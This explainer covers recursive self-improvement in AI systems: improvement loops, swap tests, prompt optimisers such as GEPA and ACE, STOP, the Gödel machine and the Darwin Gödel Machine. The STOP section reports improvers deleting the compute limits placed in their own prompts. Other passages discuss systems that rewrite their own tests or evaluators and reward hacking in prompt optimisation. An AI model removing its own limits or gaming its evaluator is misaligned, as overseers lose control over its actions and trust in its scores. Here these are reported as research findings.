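# Recursive self-improvement and self-optimising AI systems

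## What does it mean for an AI system to improve itself?

A self-improving AI system changes its own instructions, program code or internal numbers to do better at some task. If the changes also make the system better at finding further changes, the process is called recursive self-improvement, or RSI. The idea dates from the 1960s, but research on working systems is very new. For *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched a large preprint server for papers with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. They found 173 by mid-October 2026, 153 of them from that year.

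### The parts of the system

When a programmer describes a bug to a coding assistant, the assistant reads the code, edits it, runs it and reports back. The assistant is built around a model, a program that learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use doesn't change them. The context, which is all the text the model reads before it answers, differs with every request. It includes standing instructions, the bug report, the relevant files and perhaps notes from earlier jobs.

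A model alone only turns text into text. The scaffold, which many papers call a harness, is the program around the model that opens files, runs commands, stores notes and determines when to call the model again. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic.

The remaining part is the evaluator, which scores the work. For the coding assistant, it might be a suite of tests that the repaired program must pass. In other systems, it is a second model or a person. "Better" has no meaning without an evaluator, which is why *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) includes one in its definition of self-improvement.

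The assistant could also alter itself, first by rewriting its standing instructions, then by editing its scaffold (for example, adding a tool that searches old bug reports), and finally by adjusting its weights using its own successful repairs as training examples. Unlike a correction to a draft, all three changes remain after the current task ends. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, where they count a revised answer as a lasting improvement to the agent only if something reusable also changed.

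### The improvement loop

Whichever part changes, the procedure is much the same.

1. Propose. The improver, the part of the system that suggests changes, writes a candidate. It might be a new instruction to reproduce every bug before trying to fix it.
2. Test. The altered assistant works through a set of tasks and the evaluator scores the results.
3. Keep or drop. If the score beats the current version's, the altered assistant takes its place.
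4. Repeat, starting from whichever version survived.

The third step can mislead because scores are noisy, and the same assistant will not fix exactly the same bugs twice. Chen and colleagues calculate in their audit that if the scoring errors are independent and the loop keeps every new high score, 99 useless proposals will still produce 4.2 accepted "improvements" on average, so the best score rises even though the assistant is no better. A rising score inside the loop is therefore weak evidence of improvement, and the system needs a further trial on tasks that were not used to choose the changes.

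Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a real loop of this kind, AIDE², at the company Weco AI and describe it in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. One agent repeatedly rewrote the code of another, whose job was to improve programs such as machine-learning scripts. Over eight days the first agent made 99 proposals and the loop kept seven, raising the score from 0.703 to 0.778. Two repeat runs kept two and four. Given the arithmetic above, those counts prove little by themselves. The gain is credible because the final agent also beat the starting one on four outside benchmarks that had no influence on the selection. On all four, it matched or exceeded an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years.

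### Two questions to ask of any system

Self-improving systems differ in what they change and in how much of the improvement loop runs without people. Liu and colleagues organise the field in a similar way, by what changes and where the feedback comes from: people, the task environment, other AI models, or a feedback process that itself evolves. In their survey, Chen and colleagues classify systems by who validates each change. A person may review every change, or scoring may be automatic, with people auditing the outcomes and deciding what to release. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its changes with no human review.

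The two questions are independent. An assistant could edit one sentence of its instructions with nobody watching, while another could need an engineer's approval every time it retrains its weights. Eurisko, for example, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the early 1980s, stored its own rules of thumb as objects it could edit, so it could rewrite the strategies it searched with. Yet according to Ren and colleagues, its success depended heavily on a user who interpreted the output and pruned the unproductive rules by hand.

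It also helps to ask the second question about each step separately. AIDE² ran for eight days unattended, but people had chosen its tasks, its budgets and the rule for accepting a change.

### The test for recursion

Neither question settles whether a system is recursive. An assistant could retrain itself a thousand times, with no human involved, and never become any better at finding improvements. Liu and colleagues write one turn of the loop as

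X⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = I⁽ᵏ⁾(X⁽ᵏ⁾; Φ⁽ᵏ⁾)

where X is the thing under change, Φ is the feedback, I is the improver and k counts versions. (Their "improver" covers the testing and choosing as well as the proposing.) In an ordinary loop I is the same at every k. In a recursive one, I is itself among the things that change, and it changes for the better.

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) describes an early and nearly pure case of self-improvement. Its improver is a program that takes another program, a measure of that program's quality and a language model, and returns a better program. STOP then runs the improver on its own code: Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L), where L is the language model and û scores an improver by how much it raises results on other tasks.

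An improver can change without getting better, though. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), the defining question is whether a retained change alters how the system produces its next improvement. In their audit, Chen and colleagues also require the later improver to do a better job than the earlier one, which they say a swap test would show. The test gives the old and new improvers identical copies of a starting system and equal budgets, then compares the results on fresh tasks. For the coding assistant, January's improver and June's would each get a copy of the same assistant and the same computing budget, and the better improver would be the one whose copy fixed more bugs.

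The identical start matters because gains depend on the system being improved as well as on the improver. Suppose systems A and B both score zero, but any improver would gain 0.1 points from A and 0.8 from B. If the old improver worked on A and the new one on B, the new one would look eight times as good even though the two are equally capable. An improver can also look worse while it is getting better, because gains shrink as a system nears its ceiling. Watching a single run for longer does not show whether a change in gains comes from the improver or from the system.

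In *MetaRSI / RSI2*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) had an open model with 35 billion weights improve its own training data, scaffold and weights, while a higher layer revised how the system scheduled those changes. After one full round, they made two copies of the resulting system. The original improver added 4.9 points to one copy, and the updated improver, on the same budget, added 7.2 to the other. The system had therefore become better at improving itself, as measured on coding and on science and mathematics questions with checkable answers. Over five rounds, the updated line gained 26.2 points in total, against 20.7 for the other, but the gain per round shrank in both, so there was no runaway improvement.

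AIDE² does not pass, despite its paper's title. Throughout the eight-day run, the agent built by Weco's engineers made the proposals, and only the agent it was editing changed. Srikanth and colleagues then ran their own swap test, which they call an ignition test. They had the best agent from the first half of the run make the proposals and compared it with the engineers' agent, using three 50-step runs per agent, all from the same starting point. The average final scores were 0.780 for the discovered agent and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. They call this inconclusive, which is fair because three runs per agent could not reveal a small difference, and more would have cost too much. The test did not show recursion, but it leaves open whether a larger trial would.

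Few researchers run the test. Of the 90 studies in the audit that describe their own systems as RSI, 26 claim a better improver. Of those 26, 23 report some related comparison, but only four compare the old and new improvers from the same starting point and with the same budget. The newer improver did better in three of the four, including MetaRSI, and the results were mixed in the fourth, STOP.

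### From Good to the laboratories

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. His argument assumes that the machine exists and doesn't include a method for building it. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a formal design for a self-improving system, the Gödel machine, which rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite helps.

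Good's machine already exceeds human ability when it begins to improve itself, but the "seed AI" described by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, can start from much less. LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines it as a system that may begin with minimal intelligence, then reach and surpass human level by recursively rewriting its own source code without human intervention. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length study of how to make such a system benevolent, has a section on the idea.

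AI companies now use the term in a sense closer to Good's. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes increasing levels of autonomy, ending in "closing the loop", where AI agents design and train the models that succeed them. The company wrote in 2026 that such systems did not yet exist but "could arrive before most institutions are prepared", according to *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026) in Der Spiegel. Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up whose founders include the computer scientist Jeff Clune, raised more than $650 million within a few months. Clune put the chance of a self-improving AI at about ten percent within two years and fifty within five.

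The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* distinguishes two meanings of the phrase, which it labels easy and hard. In the easy version, AIs replace human researchers and develop other, better AIs. In the hard version, an AI makes a new version of itself with the same memories and goals but a more efficient design, which takes more than adjusting its weights.

### Bounded and open-ended

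The July 2026 survey by Chen and colleagues sorts 1,250 papers by what improves. Of these, 393 concern a system's behaviour in deployment, 340 its training, 318 its evaluator and 139 the research process itself, while the other 60 cover theory, limits and safety. The counts are rough because most of the sorting was done by keyword rules. The survey's main distinction, which cuts across these groups, is between bounded self-refinement and open-ended self-improvement. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator. Open-ended self-improvement changes both the system and the criteria or machinery of improvement, with no fixed external reference point.

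The coding assistant is bounded if it cannot change the test suite it works against. Its progress levels off at some point, and anyone can check the result. If it can also rewrite the tests, a rising score could mean better repairs or easier tests, and the loop contains no way to tell which. Nearly all the 1,250 papers are about bounded systems. But in 14 of the 90 RSI studies in the audit, the system changes its own evaluator, rubric or tests, and eight of those report no fixed outside reference for the changes.

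This division is easy to confuse with the test for recursion. MetaRSI is recursive because it improves its improver, but its designers put the final evaluation out of reach of every layer that can make edits. The survey's two definitions do not make clear where to place a system that changes its machinery but keeps its anchor.

### Which "self"?

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay for Tech Policy Press, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. Salvaggio argues that some signal has to mark certain changes as good, and something has to revise that signal when it stops being useful. Whether the system itself does those jobs depends on where one draws its boundary. Salvaggio compares a closed loop that cannot change direction to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. Salvaggio also cites an experiment from the summer of 2026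 in which AI agents tackled research questions from papers that human researchers had not yet published. The agents could set up the engineering, but they failed to change course when an approach was clearly not working.

The boundary of the system is hardest to draw where a company, its staff and its models improve a product together. Anthropic says that AI writes more than 80 percent of its code, but Schlak reports that its developers still have to check that code line by line. Zitong Yang, a researcher then about to join OpenAI, said in June 2026 that people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve. If the system is only the model, Claude is not improving itself, because it does much of the work for people who are building a different set of weights. The company as a whole is certainly improving itself, but so is any firm whose engineers write better tools for their own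 use.

The two questions avoid much of this problem because their answers are the same wherever one puts the boundary. The training code changes, and then the successor's weights, but the weights of the Claude that wrote the code do not. Models do most of the writing, people make most of the choices, and people are still needed for the checking in between. The swap test does not need a "self" either, only an improver that someone can exchange. The same engineers would work with last year's model and then this year's, with the same starting code and budget, and the results would be compared. This would be expensive, and it would take two matched teams because engineers who did both rounds would remember the first.

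Answering the questions cannot establish whether a model and its successor are one agent or two. The distinction hardly matters for measuring progress, but it is important to anyone who wants to know whether the first model's goals will persist in its successor.

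## How does a system optimise its own prompts and memory?

The text given to a model is the easiest part of an AI system to change. Prompt optimisation automates this. A second model, or another copy of the same one, rewrites the instructions while the original model's weights stay fixed.

Early methods relied on scores alone. In APE, from 2022, a language model wrote a batch of candidate instructions and the program kept whichever scored best. *Simplicity is Enough* (Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues, 2026) describes how OPRO, from 2023, also showed the model its earlier candidates and their scores, so each proposal could build on the last. But a score of 0.4 doesn't show which step went wrong, so *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) also gave the optimiser a full record of each attempt.

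### How GEPA works

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) uses two models. The executor attempts the tasks, and the optimiser revises the executor's prompt. People supply a starting prompt, training tasks, separate validation tasks, a scoring function and a budget of rollouts, each of which is one scored attempt at one task.

1. Start the pool. GEPA scores the starting prompt on every validation task and makes it the first member of a pool of candidates.
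2. Choose a parent. GEPA picks one prompt from the pool to revise.
3. Run a small batch. The executor attempts a few training tasks with the parent prompt. GEPA stores its reasoning, its tool calls, its scores and any text that the scoring produced, such as a compiler's error message.
4. Reflect and revise. The optimiser model reads the prompt and these records, writes down what seems to have caused the successes and failures, and proposes a new prompt.
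5. Test the revision. The executor repeats the same small batch with the new prompt. If the average score does not rise, GEPA discards the revision. If it does, GEPA scores the new prompt on every validation task and adds it to the pool.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the highest average validation score.

Some systems have several prompts, one for each stage of the work, and GEPA revises them one at a time. A variant, GEPA+Merge, also combines the best prompts for different stages from separate lines of descent.

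One of the test systems answered questions by searching a document collection twice. The starting prompt for the second search gave only the names of its inputs and output. The optimised prompt was about a page long, with instructions to look for whatever the first search had missed and examples of how to do so. For instance, if the question was about a whole region but the first search had found the population of only a small parish, the second should search for the region. The model could already do all this, but the starting prompt hadn't included the purpose of the second search.

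### How GEPA chooses a parent

Suppose the pool holds three prompts with these validation scores.

| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

GEPA selects parents only from prompts that score highest on at least one task, with probability proportional to the number of tasks on which they do so. Prompt A scores highest on tasks 1 and 3 and prompt B on task 2, so GEPA picks A two-thirds of the time and B one-third. Prompt C has the best mean score but does not score highest on any task, so it cannot be a parent. If the budget ran out at this point, GEPA would still return C, because it chooses the final prompt by mean score.

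The rule can help even though it excludes C, because A must contain something useful for task 1 that C lacks, and a search that only revised C might never find it. The rule is stricter than the usual Pareto front, which would keep C because neither A nor B matches it on all three tasks. With pass-or-fail scoring, every prompt that passes a task ties for best on it, so the prompt with the highest mean is always eligible unless it passes no tasks.

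Later tests cast some doubt on how much the rule helps. Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model. GEPA raised the average score by 12.4 points with its usual rule, compared with 6.1 when it always revised the current leader and 5.1 when it worked from the top four. But *GEPA-Curator* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes GEPA's lead author, found little difference in two of three comparisons. On a set of tasks on the GitLab website, GEPA scored 82.8 percent with its usual rule and 82.5 percent when it always revised the latest accepted prompt. On AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, the usual rule led by 0.6 points on the standard test and 3.9 on a harder one. The team used the simpler rule in their own method.

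Keeping a pool of candidate prompts still gives some protection against a bad revision. ReAPO, Dumitrescu and colleagues' optimiser, keeps no pool and always revises its latest prompt. In a task about insurance claims, one early revision told the agent to give its answer as plain text instead of using the submission tool, so some attempts ended without a scored answer. Every later prompt inherited the mistake. ReAPO finished at 80.2 percent, while GEPA, which does keep a pool, finished at 90.3 percent.

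### GEPA against reinforcement learning

The main alternative is reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights. Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a method in which the model attempts each task several times and training makes its higher-scoring attempts more likely. They allowed GRPO 24,000 rollouts per benchmark. These are the scores for Qwen3 8B, in percent.

| Benchmark | Start | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
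|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (using an outside model without leaking private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
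| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

Agrawal and colleagues say that GEPA uses up to 35 times fewer rollouts. That figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. However, the search continued to 3,593 rollouts, and no one could have known at 678 that it wouldn't find a better prompt. Counting all the rollouts in each run, GEPA used between 3.4 and 13 times fewer, which is still a large reduction. Most of GEPA's rollouts were used for validation, and it needed only 79 to 737 training rollouts to reach its best prompts.

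HotpotQA and HoVer, the two benchmarks that involve searching documents, contributed most to the average lead of six points, but GRPO won by six points on AIME.

In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) found a larger efficiency gap. In their three environments, reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times more executor calls than GEPA to converge. They chose environments where a simple trick exploits a flaw in the score, and such a trick is easy to write into a prompt.

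*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that finding a good prompt quickly does not prove that prompts can achieve everything that weight training can. Similarly, a failed search does not prove that no prompt would help. In *p1* (2026), GEPA barely improved on the base model in two mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT. The p1 method, which also changes only the prompt, made clear gains after training on just two well-chosen problems, so there were better prompts that GEPA had missed.

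*When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) studied language models playing games. A prompt optimised with GEPA made Qwen3 8B a stronger player, but still much weaker than a reference player. The paper concludes that closing the gap requires changing the model's weights. That may be right, but one unsuccessful search is weak evidence for it. The GEPA prompt also reduced the variety of the model's play. Against one opponent, the number of different games it played fell from 96 out of 200 to six. The search scored prompts only on playing strength, so it did not reward variety.

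### Do the gains last?

Noisy scores can inflate the gains of a prompt optimiser, as in any improvement loop, and Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, estimated by how much. If an optimiser tries k prompts on n validation tasks and none is really better than the starting prompt, the best will still appear to gain about

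(σ / √n) × √(2 ln k)

where σ is the standard deviation, across tasks, of the difference between the new prompt's score and the old one's. The formula is a rough guide, since it treats the candidates as independent when they usually descend from one another.

GEPA tried nine prompts on 100 HotpotQA validation tasks with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. The expected illusory gain from choosing the best of them was about 3.8 points. The observed gain was 1.3, and the chosen prompt did no better than the original on fresh tasks. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the expected illusory gain was 3.4 points and the observed gain was 6.0. The improvement held on fresh problems, where accuracy rose from 85.2 to 90.8 percent. With a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, accuracy rose from 82.8 to 90.4 percent.

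Two differences in setup can explain why the HotpotQA result seems to contradict the 20-point gain in the original study. Giummarra and colleagues supplied ten paragraphs with every question, so the prompt did not have to explain a second search. They also used newer models that reason before answering and did well with a one-line instruction. An optimiser can only help by adding instructions for things that the starting prompt leaves out and the model does not already do.

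Dumitrescu and colleagues at UiPath, which sells agent products, repeated each evaluation five times. Agrawal and colleagues had reported that GEPA scored 59.3 percent on AIME with GPT-4.1 Mini, but when Dumitrescu and colleagues ran the prompts that GEPA's developers had released, no method exceeded 50.7 percent. ReAPO mostly matched GEPA with 2.5 to 7.8 times fewer rollouts, and optimising for all six benchmarks cost $17 with ReAPO and $65 with GEPA. On one company task, answering questions about products, GEPA's prompt lowered the agent's accuracy from 83.7 to 73.3 percent.

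ReAPO is an agent that runs tests, looks through the failures and chooses how to edit the prompt, without an evolving population. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) describes a similar design, which beat GEPA on every task tested with the same number of executor calls. Much of GEPA's procedure therefore seems unnecessary, but the written record still seems to matter. When Dumitrescu and colleagues hid everything except the overall score from a GPT-4.1 Mini optimiser, the HotpotQA result fell from 68.5 to 39.3 percent. GPT-5 lost less than two points under the same restriction, perhaps because it could already write a good HotpotQA prompt without the record. On a less familiar task, scheduling meetings, hiding the record cut even GPT-5's result from 71.1 to 36.1, below the original prompt's 51.4.

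A prompt can also fit its training tasks too closely. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) optimised an agent on hard command-line tasks, then added new ones. GEPA raised the pass rate on the first set from 62.5 to 70.8 percent, but on the enlarged set its agent scored 54.5 percent, below the unoptimised agent's 56.8. That drop is weak evidence of overfitting. The percentages for the enlarged set are consistent with 22 tasks tried twice, in which case the two agents differed by one attempt in 44. Wang and colleagues also work for the company that owns the study's winning method. The prompt itself is better evidence. It grew from 5 lines to 103 after the first round and 195 after the second, and most of the additions were lessons about particular tasks.

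Results on moving optimised prompts to another model are mixed. Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts optimised on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. *Beyond the Answer* (2026), a study of scientific reasoning, found that GEPA's prompts worked best on the model used to develop them, and that Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with human-written prompts. Anyone who replaces the model should at least retest the prompt.

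### ACE and the growing playbook

GEPA stops when it has found a prompt. An agent in daily use keeps meeting new tasks and could learn from them by keeping notes. But having the model rewrite its notes after every task can make it less accurate. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) followed one agent whose notes had grown to 18,282 tokens (words or parts of words), with an accuracy of 66.7 percent. At the next step the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent it had scored without notes. They named this failure context collapse.

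Their own system, ACE, never rewrites the whole text. It stores a "playbook" of separate entries, such as a strategy that worked or a common mistake with a particular tool. Each entry has an identifier and a count of how often it has helped or harmed. The work has three parts:

- The Generator attempts a task and marks which entries were useful or misleading.
- The Reflector studies the attempt and extracts lessons from it.
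- The Curator turns those lessons into a few new or corrected entries.

Ordinary code then merges the entries into the playbook and removes near-duplicates. In the main experiments, a single model, DeepSeek-V3.1, was used for all three roles, so the gains could not have come from a stronger model's output.

Zhang and colleagues tested ACE on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate apps such as email. The plain agent averaged 42.4 percent. After practice on training tasks with the correct answers available to the Reflector, ACE reached 59.4 percent, while GEPA reached 46.4 percent. ACE could also learn during the test by updating its playbook after each task. It scored 56.1 percent this way when it started with an empty playbook and 59.5 percent when it had practised beforehand.

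More important for an agent in real use, ACE still reached 57.2 when it practised without the correct answers, since it could learn from whether its code ran. Without such a signal, the playbook can fill up with false lessons. On a task labelling terms in financial documents, ACE without answers fell from 70.7 percent to 67.3 percent as it updated its playbook during the test.

Neither ACE nor GEPA is better in general. Yu and colleagues compared them on four test sets. When Gemini 3.1 Pro did the optimising, ACE won on all four. With Claude Opus 5, ACE still led on AppWorld, but GEPA led on simulated household tasks and on customer service, where it scored 82.9 to ACE's 61.7. Which method is more efficient also depends on the set-up. Zhang and colleagues found that ACE needed 357 rollouts on AppWorld, while GEPA needed 1,434. When Yu and colleagues gave both methods the same rollout budget,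 ACE cost $769 across three benchmarks and GEPA cost $133.

### Can the optimiser improve too?

GEPA and ACE improve an agent's text without changing the procedure that produces the improvements, so their self-improvement is not recursive.

Promptbreeder, which Chrisantha Fernando and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, evolved part of its method for improving prompts along with the prompts themselves. Each member of its population combined task prompts with a mutation prompt, an instruction that told the model how to alter a task prompt. Promptbreeder changed the mutation prompts too, and a mutation prompt survived if the task prompts that accompanied it scored well. The score was an indirect measure of a mutation prompt's quality, because a poor one could survive by accompanying a task prompt that was already good.

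*The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (Hu, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon master's thesis, tested a more recent form of the idea. It gave ACE's optimiser its own memory, separate from the agent's playbook, so that the optimiser could get better at writing lessons. In one of two versions, the optimiser built up this memory beforehand by retrying tasks offline. Neither version reliably beat the corresponding ACE-style baseline on AppWorld. With a smaller model, the optimiser with memory wrote a much longer playbook and the agent did worse.

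*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a system that evolves the skills an agent uses to build its context, whereas ACE follows a routine fixed in advance. The paper reports that the system reached a higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer rollouts, and that the contexts it built ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task.

The two results may be compatible. Hu's agent met each task only once, as agents often do in real use, while the other system learned from a set of training tasks. Improving an optimiser requires evidence about which of its past changes worked, and that evidence is scarce when every task is new. Beating ACE is also weaker evidence than passing the swap test, which would compare the system's evolved skills with its own earlier ones from the same starting point.

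### When a failure teaches the wrong lesson

Hu then tried ACE on Toolathlon, a harder benchmark with more varied tools and tasks, and found no consistent improvement over agents that kept no playbook. AppWorld's tasks share the same apps and interfaces, so a lesson from one often helps with the next. This may explain the difference, but the experiment could not confirm this.

To look for other causes, Hu built an automated audit and applied it to 74 tasks that agents frequently failed. The audit found something wrong with the benchmark in all 74 cases, but a supported fault in the agent in only 35. In the other 39, it found nothing that the agent clearly should have done differently, yet a system like ACE would still have tried to extract a lesson. Since Hu had picked tasks with many failures, these figures don't show how common faults are in Toolathlon as a whole.

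Yu and colleagues give an example of how this does harm. An agent fails to buy something because the shop's purchase button is temporarily broken. The optimiser tells the agent to look for other ways to buy things, and the agent follows this bad advice long after the button works again. In their tests, GEPA learned to solve nearly all of 16 fixable tasks when the rest of its training set was easy. When they replaced the easy tasks with impossible ones, or with ones that passed and failed unpredictably, GEPA never solved more than 12 of the 16.

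Testing each revision before accepting it gives only partial protection, because the test scores are noisy too and the optimiser has already learned from the bad example. Yu and colleagues instead added a curator model that reads the history of every task. It skips tasks whose failures seem to have an outside cause, returns to them later in case that has changed, and shows the optimiser an earlier success to compare with a new failure. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the optimiser, the curator raised GEPA's score from 38.0 to 58.7 percent on AppWorld's standard test and from 27.8 to 46.2 percent on its harder one. A cheaper version of the method, limited to GEPA's total cost, still scored higher than GEPA on seven of eight test sets.

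They also tried a much simpler rule, which set a task aside for a while after three successes or three failures in a row. On AppWorld, where the scoring is reliable, this worked about as well as the curator's own choice of tasks. On the GitLab tasks it did slightly worse than plain GEPA. A judge model scores those tasks and can mark similar results differently, so counting passes and failures cannot distinguish between a task the agent could learn and one the judge scores inconsistently.

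## How does a system rewrite its own code or weights?

A system that rewrites itself needs a way to tell good edits from bad ones. A bad prompt makes an agent perform worse, but a bad edit to its code can stop it from running, and then it cannot undo the mistake. The first rigorous design required a mathematical proof that an edit was good, while the systems people have actually built run tests instead.

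### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with two parts. One part deals with the outside world, for example by controlling a robot, and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other part searches for proofs about the whole program, itself included.

The program starts with a set of axioms. They describe the hardware, the program's own code and whatever its designers know about the environment. They also include a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. Here the number is typically the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life, with computing time counted as a cost. The searcher keeps producing pairs, each consisting of a possible rewrite and an attempted proof, until it proves a statement of this form:

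*Making this rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is.*

The machine then makes the rewrite, which can replace any of its software, even the proof searcher.

Under this rule, a proof that switching now is better has to account for better rewrites the machine might find later, because leaving the code as it is lets the search continue. Schmidhuber shows that every rewrite the machine accepts is therefore the best available, given its axioms, its resources and its initial way of searching, so it cannot accept a small improvement that rules out a larger one.

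The drawback is that the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine would miss some good rewrites even with unlimited computing power. A real machine would also miss any rewrite whose proof needs more time or memory than it has.

Proving that a change will help is much harder in practice for a system built on a language model. If a coding assistant adds a tool that runs tests, the benefit depends on how a model with billions of weights reacts to the tool's output and on which bugs people bring to it. Nobody knows how to write axioms that would predict either. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same point, that a testing tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another, and therefore replaces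 the proof with a benchmark. This makes self-modification practical, but a benchmark result covers only the tasks tested, not the machine's whole future as a proof would.

### STOP: an improver that edits itself

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* had already used testing in this way in 2023, with an improver that works on its own code. The initial improver prompted GPT-4 for several better versions of a program, scored them and returned the best.

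The researchers scored each improver on a puzzle called learning parity with noise. A program sees labelled strings of bits, with some of the labels wrong, and has to work out which bits determine the label. With GPT-4, the average score on fresh puzzles rose over the first few rounds of self-improvement, but with the weaker GPT-3.5 and Mixtral it fell. Self-editing therefore needs a model that is already good enough at writing improvers.

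GPT-4 rewrote the improver to use well-known search methods such as genetic algorithms and simulated annealing. The researchers tested one improver that had been through four rounds on five new problems, and it beat the original on all five. The score rose from 21.2 to 75.1 percent on 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, but only from 20.6 to 22.1 on a version of the quadratic assignment problem.

In STOP, the researchers first wrote the limits on computing into the improver's own prompt, but later versions of the improver deleted them. The researchers then moved the limits into the scoring function, which the improver could call but not edit. They do not call STOP full recursive self-improvement, because GPT-4 itself never changes.

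### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) applies the idea to a complete coding agent. Editing an agent's code is a coding task, so an agent that becomes a better programmer should also become better at editing itself.

The first agent was deliberately basic. It was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a tool for running commands and a file editor that could only view or replace whole files. The DGM then ran for 80 iterations, each producing one new agent.

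1. Keep an archive. The archive starts with the first agent and collects its working descendants.
2. Choose a parent. The DGM picks an agent from the archive at random, favouring those with high scores and few working children.
3. Diagnose a failure. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up like a request to a software developer.
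4. Edit the code. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
5. Test the child. On SWE-bench, a set of real bugs and feature requests from open-source Python projects, each child first tries ten tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more. A child that solves over 40 percent and ranks in the archive's top two tries another 140.
6. Add it to the archive. The child goes in if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

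In step 2, an agent's chance of selection is proportional to

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where a is its score, as a fraction, and n is its number of working children. An agent that solves half the tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 30 percent and has no children gets 0.12, so the weaker agent is slightly more likely to be the next parent. This gives the search a way back from dead ends. In the SWE-bench run, the line that led to the best agent twice passed through a child that scored lower than its parent.

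### What the Darwin Gödel Machine achieved

The best agent solved 50.0 percent of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0 percent. Among other changes, the DGM had given the agent an editing tool that could replace part of a file, and a routine that made several attempts at a task and had a model pick the best.

On Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent on the 50 tasks that guided the search. On the full benchmark, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The gain was smaller on the full benchmark, as expected when a search selects the version with the highest score, but most of the improvement remained.

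The improvements also carried over to other settings, but unevenly. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, twice the first agent's score, while the agent developed on Polyglot scored 24.5 percent on SWE-bench, against 20.0 for the first agent. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its model, the SWE-bench agent scored 59.5 percent, compared with 19.0 for the first agent using the same model. But the agent that the DGM developed on Polyglot with o3-mini scored little more than one point above the first agent when both used either Claude model. Some of the changes seem to have been general improvements, while others seem to have suited a particular model.

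Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the DGM with one part removed or simplified. These are the best scores, in percent.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Always picks the top scorer as parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

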